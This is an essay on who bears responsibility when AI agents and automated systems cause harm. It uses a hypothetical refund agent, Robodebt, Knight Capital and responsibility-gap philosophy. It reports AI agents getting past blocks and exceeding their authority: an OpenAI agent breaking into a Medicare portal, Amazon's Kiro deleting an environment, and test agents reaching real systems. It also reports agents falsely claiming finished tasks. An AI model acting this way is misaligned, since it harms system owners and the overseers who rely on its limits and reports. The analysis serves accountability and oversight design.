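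Elish developed the idea from case histories, which don't show how often organisations blame the wrong person. The person nearest a failure can still be responsible for it. If the reviewer had 20 refunds to check, three minutes for each and the delivery dates on her screen, and she approved them all without looking, she would be largely responsible for the failure.

### Fewer checkpoints, or responsibility for batches

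Romanchuk and Bondar see three options, each with a drawback. An organisation can slow the system down to the speed of its reviewers, which for the retailer would mean giving up 92% of the agent's decisions. It can make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. Or it can let the system decide and accept the consequences as an organisation, though they concede that nobody would still be responsible for the individual decision.

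They give less attention to having the same reviewers check fewer decisions. Shi and DiFranzo would focus human review on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect someone other than the person who delegated the task. The table compares three ways for the retailer's reviewer to spend her 40 hours. The third assumes that software outside the agent holds back the 300 weekly requests that don't fit the list of allowed acts, including every late request.

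| What the reviewer checks | Time for each | What happens to the five late refunds |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 14.4 seconds | All five pass in front of her, and she probably misses most |
| 800 decisions chosen at random | 3 minutes | She has a 34% chance each week of finding at least one |
| The 300 held-back requests, plus 500 others at random | 3 minutes | She sees all five before payment and passes them to the manager |

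The last arrangement is clearly the best for late refunds, a problem somebody has already anticipated. The 500 random checks are meant to find other mistakes. If the agent made one of these five times a week among the remaining 9,700 decisions, the reviewer would have a 23% chance of finding it in any one week and a 93% chance within ten weeks. About 50 such mistakes would have gone through over those ten weeks.

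The sorting must not depend on the agent, because an agent that doesn't recognise day 34 as late won't hold the request back.

Making one person responsible for a whole batch covers the decisions that nobody reads. The head of customer service could answer for a week's refunds without opening most of them, provided that she knew the rules, received the results of the random checks and could stop the agent. If she couldn't stop it, she would be another crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had no power to prevent. She would also have to accept that some refunds will be wrong, which is reasonable when a mistake costs the retailer £40 and the customer nothing.

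Making a manager answer for decisions as a batch is harder to defend when the harm falls on a person whose case nobody read. The patients suing Cigna say that the company led them to believe it would assess their claims individually. A manager who answered for 300,000 denials as a batch might notice that too many were being overturned on appeal, but she would not have assessed any patient's claim individually. Where people are entitled to have someone consider their own case, the organisation has to employ enough reviewers to do it or let the system decide fewer cases.

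## Telling a testing failure from an authorisation failure

When the late refunds are discovered, the executive who approved the refund agent and the head of testing will probably blame each other. The executive can argue that a competent test would have exposed the problem, while the head of testing can argue that no test covers everything and that someone let the agent decide anyway. Both arguments are reasonable, and an investigator can check the premises they depend on.

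### The argument against the testers

The executive's argument runs as follows:

1. A competent test would have exposed the late refunds before launch.
2. Running such a test was the testers' job.
3. If they had run it, the retailer would have corrected the agent or delayed the launch.
4. The refunds therefore happened because the testers failed.

The main objection to premise 1 is that it judges the testers unfairly, with hindsight. Anyone who knows about the refund on day 34 can write a test for day 34, but before launch the testers had to choose from a huge number of possible cases, such as customers who pay with two cards, return the wrong item or write in Welsh.

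An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by giving the refund policy and the original testing budget to a tester who hasn't heard about the late refunds, and asking her to choose test cases. The policy has a 30-day limit, so she would probably try a request on either side of it. She would be much less likely to think of a customer who writes from two email addresses and gets paid twice. Premise 1 is therefore strong for late refunds but weak for double payments.

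Premise 2 depends on the testers having known the limits and had time to test them. If their brief was only to "check that the agent resolves refund requests", they may never have seen the policy. They may also have asked for two weeks and been given three days. In either case, whoever wrote the brief or set the deadline would be largely responsible for the missing test.

Premise 3 assumes that someone would have acted on a failed test. Companies sometimes launch products with known defects, and sometimes for good reasons. If the executive would have signed the launch form without reading the test report, better testing alone would not have prevented any of the refunds, though the testers would still have done their job badly.

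### The argument against the authoriser

The head of testing argues:

1. No set of tests could cover every request.
2. Someone nevertheless let the agent decide refunds.
3. Whoever lets a system decide is responsible for whatever the tests could not rule out.
4. The refunds therefore happened because the authoriser failed.

Premise 1 is true, as the statistics of rare failures show, but it doesn't prove that the tests couldn't have covered this request. No driving test covers every road, but an examiner who never checks whether learners stop at red lights has left out something obvious.

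The word "let" in premise 2 is ambiguous, because the executive approved the launch but may never have thought about late requests. Loris Degioanni, technology chief of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that much of what people call an agent's autonomy is the agent "filling in the blanks we leave for them". On that view, the executive left the question of late refunds open when she should have decided it. That can also be a failure, but it differs from deciding that late refunds were acceptable, and the remedy is to write the limit down.

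Premise 3 is the weakest. It would make the authoriser responsible for every error that got past the tests, however careless the testers had been. It also leaves out what the testers told her. If they reported that the agent respected every policy limit, though nobody had checked this, she had some reason to rely on their report.

Accepting a risk is not always a failure either. Five late refunds of £40 a week cost the retailer £200. An executive who knew this might sensibly accept that loss to avoid employing people to handle 10,000 requests. But she could make that decision only if someone had told her about the risk or she had asked.

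The two arguments conflict only if exactly one party failed, and neither gives a reason to believe that. The tests may have omitted an obvious case while the executive also failed to set a limit.

### Four questions for an investigator

Asking about each safeguard separately is more useful. An investigator should answer these questions using the rules that applied, and the facts people could have known, when they made their choices.

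| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision break a written rule? | Testers and reviewers had a standard to apply, if someone gave it to them | Someone probably failed to state a limit |
| Would an affordable test have shown it? | The testers failed, or whoever set their brief and budget did | The risk remained, and the authoriser had to decide whether to accept it |
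| Had anyone entitled to do so allowed this kind of decision? | The decision was sanctioned, and the authoriser has to defend the choice to allow it | Someone gave the system permission that exceeded its authority |
| Could the reviewer have stopped it? | The reviewer may have failed | The review was not a safeguard, and whoever designed it has to explain why |

Whether a test was worth running depends on its cost and on the harm it could have prevented. A tester could check 30 late requests in an hour, at two minutes each, and the late refunds cost about £10,400 a year, so that test was clearly worth running. Finding the same fault with 6,000 random requests would take 200 hours, or £3,000 at £15 an hour. That might still be worthwhile for the retailer, but not for one a tenth of its size, which would lose only about £1,040 a year. If the error could send someone to prison, 200 hours of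 testing would be well worth it for either retailer.

The question about permission to decide includes the word "entitled" because people sometimes allow things they have no authority to allow. An engineer who sets the agent's limit to 60 days has allowed it to pay on day 34, but she has no authority over the refund policy. An investigator who asked only whether someone had allowed the payment would get a yes and might stop there.

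Whether the reviewer is responsible depends on what she could have done with the time, evidence and powers she had, not on the duties in her job description.

### When no single correction would have been enough

A single unauthorised decision can result from several failures. Suppose a late refund goes out only if the tests miss the problem, the payment system has no limit and the reviewer overlooks the request. Correcting any one of these failures would have prevented the refund, so nobody can say that their failure made no difference.

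Responsibility is harder to assign when one failure hides the effect of another. Suppose the testers left out late requests and the executive signed the launch form without reading the test report. She would have signed even if the testers had included late requests, and reading the report would not have helped her because it didn't cover them. The testers and the executive can each truthfully claim that doing their own job properly would not have prevented any of the refunds. An investigator who accepts both claims as excuses will conclude that nobody failed, even though the refunds would not have happened if both had done their jobs.

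The investigator should therefore look for a set of corrections that together would have prevented the harm, but would not have done so if any one were left out. She counts each failure that the set corrects as a contribution to the harm. This follows the reasoning behind the legal test of a necessary element in a sufficient set. She then asks whether each person met their own duty, without treating either the testers' lapse or the executive's as an excuse for the other.

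She should also look for a repair that works on its own, such as a payment system that rejects every refund after day 30. The retailer should build that limit first. It should still improve its tests and make sure someone reads the reports, because payment limits may not stop the next problem.

### Robodebt: software that worked without a lawful basis

From 2015 to 2020, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme that used automation to claim back welfare payments. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services averaged yearly income figures from the tax office to look for overpayments, according to the Australian technology publication Information Age.

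An invented case shows why averaging goes wrong. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The calculation therefore shows her earning $500 a fortnight while she was on benefits and earning nothing, and it may treat part of her benefit as a debt.

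The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA (2024). The scheme therefore broke a written rule that takes precedence over any department's policy.

The Robodebt software could have passed a test of whether it averaged incomes correctly, because the department wanted incomes averaged. Comparing its results with people's payslips would soon have revealed false debts. Such a test was affordable for a scheme that had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But the method would have been unlawful even if its results had been accurate.

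The most important failure was one of authorisation. The government had approved the scheme, but only Parliament could change the Act, and no minister or official was entitled to approve a calculation that the Act did not permit. The Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that point go to ministers with the proposal.

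Holmes also described "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of legal foundation hidden, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. She concluded that one senior official knew the original proposal was misleading and stayed silent. An authoriser misled by officials is less to blame than one who knew, though Holmes also criticised how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

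People who could have stopped the scheme received warnings. According to the Prime Minister's statement, ministers ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers for almost five years. That is a government criticising its political opponents, but the scheme did continue until after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's finding that the system was "extremely rigid" and that its coded rules would stay until a person changed them.

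One correction probably would not have been enough to fix Robodebt. Testing the calculation against payslips would have revealed false debts, but complaints revealed them too, and the scheme continued. Someone with the power to stop it also had to act on the evidence. For the same reason, the officials who designed the calculation cannot excuse themselves by saying that ministers would have ignored a better test.

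The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had trouble establishing who had known what. According to an excerpt from its report, it had so little direct evidence that it relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents. It recommended standards for recording important decisions and discussions in the public service.

### Knight Capital: a missed server and 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody claimed that the software's decisions were authorised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set out the causes in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

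The software took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that did this work, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new function started Power Peg on the missed server.

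Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order. Knight moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. On 1 August, the function therefore kept sending orders for shares it had already traded. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight had a written limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. The limit might have helped, but the firm had not linked it to any control that would stop trading. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

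Simple checks would probably have exposed the fault. The SEC named two such checks, having a second person review the installation or retesting Power Peg in 2005. It also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have detected the excess orders even if nobody knew Power Peg existed, just as comparing dates would detect late refunds even if nobody knew why the agent paid them.

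People at Knight also received a warning. From 8:01 that morning, a system sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to act. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The SEC's finding that people ignored these emails supports criticism of the firm for sending an important error as routine mail, but it is weak evidence against any one recipient. The SEC does not report how many other automated messages the recipients received that morning, or how many recipients would have recognised the name of a function that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

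The criticism of the missing second check depends less on hindsight. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code, so the firm knew how to write them. It had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

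After trading went wrong, staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, which increased the losses.

Knight's chief executive had also signed for inadequate controls. The market rules required him to certify each year that the firm's controls complied, but the certificate he signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. He did not notice the difference, and eight senior employees had signed internal statements with a similar mistake. Both he and the executive who signed the refund agent's launch form approved something less specific than they believed.

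At Knight, unlike in Robodebt, correcting a single failure might have been enough. The SEC found that either a second check of the servers or acting on the emails could have averted the losses, but a second technician might also have missed the server. The SEC brought its case against the firm for its lack of controls, not against the technician who missed the server. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013), so no court tested them.

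### Amazon's coding agent and "user error"

In December 2025 part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, stopped working after engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to it. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. They said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

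Amazon published a reply disputing this account. It attributed the interruption to "user error", saying someone had configured a role with the wrong access, and argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the event brief and extremely limited. The interruption affected only a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

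The two accounts also differ on whether there was another incident. Employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been at the centre of an earlier disruption. In its reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet in its statement to the newspaper, Amazon referred to "both instances" and said that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Something apparently happened, but the public evidence doesn't show what it affected.

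The accounts differ less on responsibility than they seem to, because both describe an agent with more access than anyone had deliberately decided to give it. Amazon told the newspaper that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions.

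The employees also said that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has not confirmed this directly, but it afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The change suggests that Amazon thought a second person could prevent a repeat, but it is not an admission that the lack of one caused the problem.

"User error" is therefore a partial answer at best. It points to the engineer who started the agent, but someone else may have given the role too much access, and someone decided that agents would inherit their users' permissions. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the same mistake, but objects that an AI agent made this one.

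Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to protect its reputation, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous and some employees doubted the company's push for AI tools. One senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", but only after they had happened. Evidence from before December, such as an internal warning about inherited permissions, would settle the matter better than either statement.

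### OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site had blocked the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent copied non-public statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

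Whoever set the agent's task had allowed it to look for public statistics. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI allowed it to break into the site, and the company told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend". Even a written instruction from OpenAI would not have authorised the access, because only Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was entitled to grant access to its files.

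It is harder to say whether a test would have revealed the behaviour, because OpenAI was still training and evaluating the model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. A test on the open internet can do real damage if the agent fails it. OpenAI could have first tested the agent on a copy of a website that refused it access, and observed what it did next. That seems an ordinary test for an agent whose job is to collect data, though this too is easier to say after June 2026.

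No reviewer was in a position to stop the agent at the time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, in a review of past activity. The company says it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. It says this let it notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. Live monitoring was therefore possible by the autumn, which is some evidence that OpenAI could have had it in June.

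Searching old records is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. By then it had informed over 100 organisations worldwide.

The delay after the discovery was a separate failure. OpenAI waited another 30 days, until 10 September, to tell the government, and then emailed an address that Services Australia uses for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. Services Australia was responsible for some of the delay after the email arrived, but not for the 84 days before it.

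OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email, so the agency's own records had evidently not alerted anyone to it.

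In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Mandatory reporting would address the 30 days of silence, but not the 54 days in which OpenAI had not noticed anything, because a company can only report what it has found.

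### When a partner sets up the test

Responsibility is more divided when one company's model causes harm in a test that another company set up. Raftari describes incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet. Google's Gemini also reached real organisations during a test by the security company Irregular. The cause there is less certain because Google had published no technical report when Raftari wrote in September 2026.

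A developer that never checked whether the model had outside access can't excuse itself by pointing to the partner's misconfiguration that allowed it. Before the first run, either company could have tried to open an outside website from the test environment. That would have taken a few seconds and required no knowledge of how the model would behave. Unless their contract assigns the check to one of them, both had reason to make it, and neither can use the other's omission as an excuse.

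The way a tester designs a task can also contribute to unauthorised actions. Live Science reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. Some tasks were misconfigured so that the intended goal was difficult or impossible to reach, and some agents then looked for other ways to proceed.

A later review can also miss an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching 141,006 test sessions. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, which it found only when it examined sessions the first review had left out. An investigator who reports that there were no other cases should therefore say which records she searched.

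### The late refunds

The four questions have clear answers for the refund on day 34. The payment broke the 30-day rule. An hour of testing would probably have revealed the problem. Nobody with the authority to let the agent pay late requests had done so. The policy left those requests to the manager, and the launch form did not mention them. The reviewer had 10,000 decisions a week and could not have stopped the payment.

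Small changes in the facts would lead to different conclusions:

| What the investigator finds | Rule broken? | Affordable test? | Allowed by someone entitled? | Could the reviewer have stopped it? | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has paid late requests since launch | Yes | Yes | No | No | Testing, authorisation and the design of the review |
| An order came in two parcels, and the agent counted from the later one | Unclear | Only once someone has settled the policy | Unclear | No | The policy |
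| Months after launch, the agent began to follow customers' reviews | Yes | Probably not before launch | No | No | Authorisation without an enforced limit, and monitoring |
| An engineer removed the 30-day check during a postal strike and never restored it | Yes | Yes, by repeating the launch tests | Not after the strike | No | The handling of the change |
| The reviewer had three minutes and the delivery date, but approved late requests unread | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Testing, authorisation and the reviewer |

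The postal strike case most resembles Knight Capital. The agent passed an adequate test at launch, but someone later changed the software around it and nobody retested the agent. Criticising the original testers would be a mistake, and adding more cases to the launch tests would not help unless someone ran the tests after every change.

In the original case, the executive and the head of testing are both partly responsible. The head of testing should explain why no test went past day 30, and the executive should explain why she approved an agent without stating which refunds it could pay. If the testing team never received the policy, most of his share of the responsibility passes to whoever briefed them. If his report assured the executive that the agent followed the policy, some of her share passes to him. The reviewer is the only person the investigator has no reason to fault on these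 facts, though her name may be on every late refund.

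## Whether people can be blamed for what they could not see

The executive who approved the refund agent and the head of testing may each admit to a failure and still reject blame for the late refunds. Neither chose to pay on day 34 or knew that the agent had done so.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an outcome. Under the control condition, the person must have been able to affect the outcome by choosing between real alternatives. Under the knowledge condition, they must have known the facts that mattered or, on a looser version, have been able to find them out. Nobody at the retailer seems to meet either condition for the refund on day 34. The agent selected the payment, and no employee saw it. An engineer could have switched the agent off that afternoon, but she knew of no reason to, so she had no practical control over the refund.

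An agent can also give people false beliefs. In several of Shapira and colleagues' laboratory cases, agents reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed that they had not. The researchers also judged that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to consult their owner. If the retailer expected its agent to flag doubtful refunds, staff would have taken the lack of flags to mean that there were none.

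These excuses all concern the payment, but the executive controlled whether she signed, and she could see that the launch form set no limits. Philosophers disagree about whether that justifies blaming her for what followed.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that it may not be enough comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He explains that the operator is traditionally responsible for what a machine does while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine is flawed. For example, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

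Machines that learn fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves a passenger stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The lift had to experiment in order to learn, and its manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they had enough knowledge of its behaviour and control over it.
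2. Programmers lose control as they move from writing every instruction to training neural networks, whose contents they cannot read or check for errors.
3. A machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, in place of a fixed program.
4. A machine that has to adapt must learn while it works, so it will make mistakes while it works.
5. In more and more situations people cannot supervise the machine, because it has better information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
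6. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot do what they do.

He concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for a growing class of machine actions, and that society cannot avoid the problem by giving up the machines.

Premise 2 is true of the refund agent's model, since no engineer can tell by inspecting it what it will do on day 34. But the payment software around the model is conventional, and an engineer could have written a 30-day limit into it. Whether premises 3 and 4 are true depends on how the retailer builds the agent. Many agents use a model that stays the same while it serves customers. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory could rewrite their own memory files and operating instructions, but a retailer can decide whether to allow that.

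Premise 5 treats expensive supervision as impossible. The retailer could have hired more reviewers but chose not to, and whoever made that choice had both control and knowledge at the time. Premise 6 is false for refunds, which employees used to handle and which mostly require comparing two dates.

Matthias accepts in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. For the retailer it is the main point, because the strongest criticism of the executive is about the launch. He also dismisses statistics, because knowing how well 97% of lifts perform does not rule out an error. He is right about any single refund, but an executive who knows that one decision in 2,000 will break the policy can decide whether to accept that rate, and can be responsible if she does.

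The gap he describes is therefore narrower than he suggests, but it still includes errors that no reasonable test, limit or check would have prevented.

### Four gaps and a missing trace

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. The table applies their scheme to decisions that leave no useful trace.

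| Gap | What is lacking | Example | What a missing trace does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | The executive and the head of testing both have an excuse | Makes it hard to prove who knew what |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The manager cannot tell a colleague why the agent paid | Removes the material for an explanation |
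| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to a public body that can judge them | A benefits office cannot explain a false debt | Removes the material for an explanation |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | Engineers think their job is to connect the agent, not to limit it | Keeps back the bad news that might prompt them to act |

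A missing trace most directly weakens the two kinds of accountability, but restoring it would not necessarily make anyone blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a complex system may be understandable only after the event, and only to a few specialists with plenty of time. If an engineer works out in August why the agent made a payment in May, that does not show that anyone could have predicted the payment beforehand.

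They give three reasons to care about the culpability gap. People who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of a crash, but he had control when he started drinking. Tracing moves the blame back to that earlier choice. Porter, in a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, similarly traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider a manager at a car company culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads if she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

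Suppose the retailer's executive knew at launch that one reviewer would have to review 10,000 decisions a week and that nobody would compare refund dates with delivery dates. In that case, she knowingly released a system the retailer could not monitor, so tracing gives a reason to blame her.

It is harder to say how much she must have foreseen. A sensible test is whether she could foresee this general kind of harm, money leaving against policy without anyone noticing, and whether she took reasonable precautions. If she had ordered a daily comparison of the dates and it had failed because of a fault nobody could have found, tracing would lead back to a careful decision, and she would not be to blame. A stricter test, under which she had to foresee late refunds in particular, would make tracing fail unless someone had mentioned them. If a vague sense that something might go wrong were enough,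 she would be to blame for every error the agent ever makes, including those no care could have prevented.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would apply a similar test before launch. For each relevant action of a system, they want at least one person who understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that others may hold her responsible for it, and can fulfil that role. The retailer had no such person for late refunds, so it had a responsibility vacuum.

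### Culpable ignorance

Even if the executive never thought of late requests, and so never knowingly took a risk, not knowing is a poor excuse if she should have found out. Whether she should have depends on whether she had a reason to look, what looking would have required and whether it was her job.

The head of testing could have found the problem in about an hour, so he is to blame for not knowing about it unless nobody gave him the refund policy. The manager who handles late refund requests is less to blame. If 50 requests arrive each week and the agent wrongly pays 5, her queue shrinks by only a tenth, which she could easily put down to chance. If her queue had emptied on the day the agent launched, she would have been to blame for not asking why.

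Ignorance also becomes harder to excuse with time. Nobody had much reason to look for late refunds in the first week, but after a year, whoever was in charge of refunds should have asked someone to check the dates.

Some philosophers hold that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it began with a choice they knew to be wrong, such as deleting a report unread to avoid bad news. On this view, an executive who never thought to ask about late requests is blameless. Others reply that she is to blame because she could and should have thought of such an obvious question. The reply is more convincing for people in charge of a system, because otherwise an executive who asked no questions would be safer from blame than one who asked, learned of the risk and misjudged it.

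### Denying that there is a gap

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more limited argument by Simpson and Müller, who accept that nobody may be to blame for some harms caused by AI but deny that this is new or a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if it reduced the overall risk, minimised the risk to each person and failed as rarely as technology allows.

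The late refunds fit this position well, since we can establish who set the limits and who chose the tests without a new theory of responsibility. The retailer would also fail Simpson and Müller's standard, because the late refunds were easy to prevent.

Matthias describes a harder case, a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a false diagnosis is harmed, yet the designers may have made the right trade-off.

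Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are reasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller's standard risks leaving this decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. For a similar reason, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in negligence cases. The objection is good where strangers bear the risk, but it matters less when a retailer is deciding how much of its own money it is willing to lose.

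### Responsibility without fault

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy. In his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything the duty required. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only tell them that he took care and could not have prevented it.

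Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who promised a trip to the beach today but could not go has a reason to go tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer protect the child, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. He can still avoid blame by showing that he took proper care, so this is not strict liability.

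Many philosophers would disagree with Kiener that the driver is answerable. Shoemaker, whom Kiener cites, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so he thinks the driver is not. Kiener concedes that he has no conclusive argument, only what he considers the best explanation of what the driver owes.

Suppose the refund agent sends a customer's £40 to a stranger despite good tests and a sound list of allowed acts. In Kiener's view, the head of customer service should explain the error to the customer and help put it right, but nobody should reproach her for it. Her explanation need not be detailed, so she can still give one if the log doesn't show why the agent chose the stranger's account. Other employees may owe explanations too, because Kiener thinks AI makes many people answerable, including engineers, testers and users, and that the difficulty lies in dealing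 with so many.

Goetze (2022) similarly argues that even if no human is to blame for what an autonomous system does, the computing professionals who developed it ought to take responsibility because of their special connection to it. That connection is strong for the engineer who gave the refund agent access to old orders, and weaker for the developers of the underlying model, who never saw the retailer's policy.

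Both proposals give an injured customer someone to turn to, which may be what she most wants, but neither justifies blaming or punishing anyone.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it becomes hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where large teams build software in parts. AI adds more contributors. In an example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, an automated car's crash may involve the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data the system learned from and several public agencies.

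Small contributions can add up even when none seems serious alone. Suppose five teams each make a change to the refund agent, each change causes one late refund a week, and the retailer investigates a change only if it causes at least three a week. Every team stays within the rule, but the agent still pays five refunds late each week. Whoever decided to apply the rule to each change rather than to the total has more to explain than any of the teams.

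Knowledge can also be divided among several people. The engineer knew that the payment software accepted old orders, the tester knew that he had not tried any late requests, and the manager knew that late requests were hers to decide. Anyone who knew all three facts would have seen the risk, but nobody knew all three. Judged separately, each of them may fail to meet the knowledge condition for blame, even though the retailer had all the information it needed.

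Blame then depends on whether any of them should have passed on what they knew, and on whether it was someone's job to combine that information. If it was nobody's job, the person who organised the launch can be criticised for leaving it undone, even if she knew none of the three facts. An organisation that doesn't ask these questions may blame the employee nearest the failure, even if that employee had little control over it (a "moral crumple zone").

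### Two managers and one failure

Suppose Amy and Beth run customer service in two regions. Each approves a copy of the same agent after the same tests, with the same limits and random checks. In Beth's region, a customer happens to write a message of a kind that nobody thought to test, and her agent responds by sending 50 refunds to a stranger's account. Amy's region never receives such a message, and her agent works as intended.

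Philosophers call it moral luck when the blame or praise a person deserves seems to depend on something outside her control. If blame depends on control and knowledge, Amy and Beth deserve equal blame, because they made the same choice on the same evidence. Neither deserves any if the choice was careful, but both do if it was careless, even though Amy was luckier.

Many people would still treat Beth differently, and Kiener's distinction explains how they can do so fairly. Unlike Amy, Beth has 50 customers to answer to. She should apologise to them, find out what happened and make sure they get their money. These duties follow from the outcome and are not a penalty for being a worse manager.

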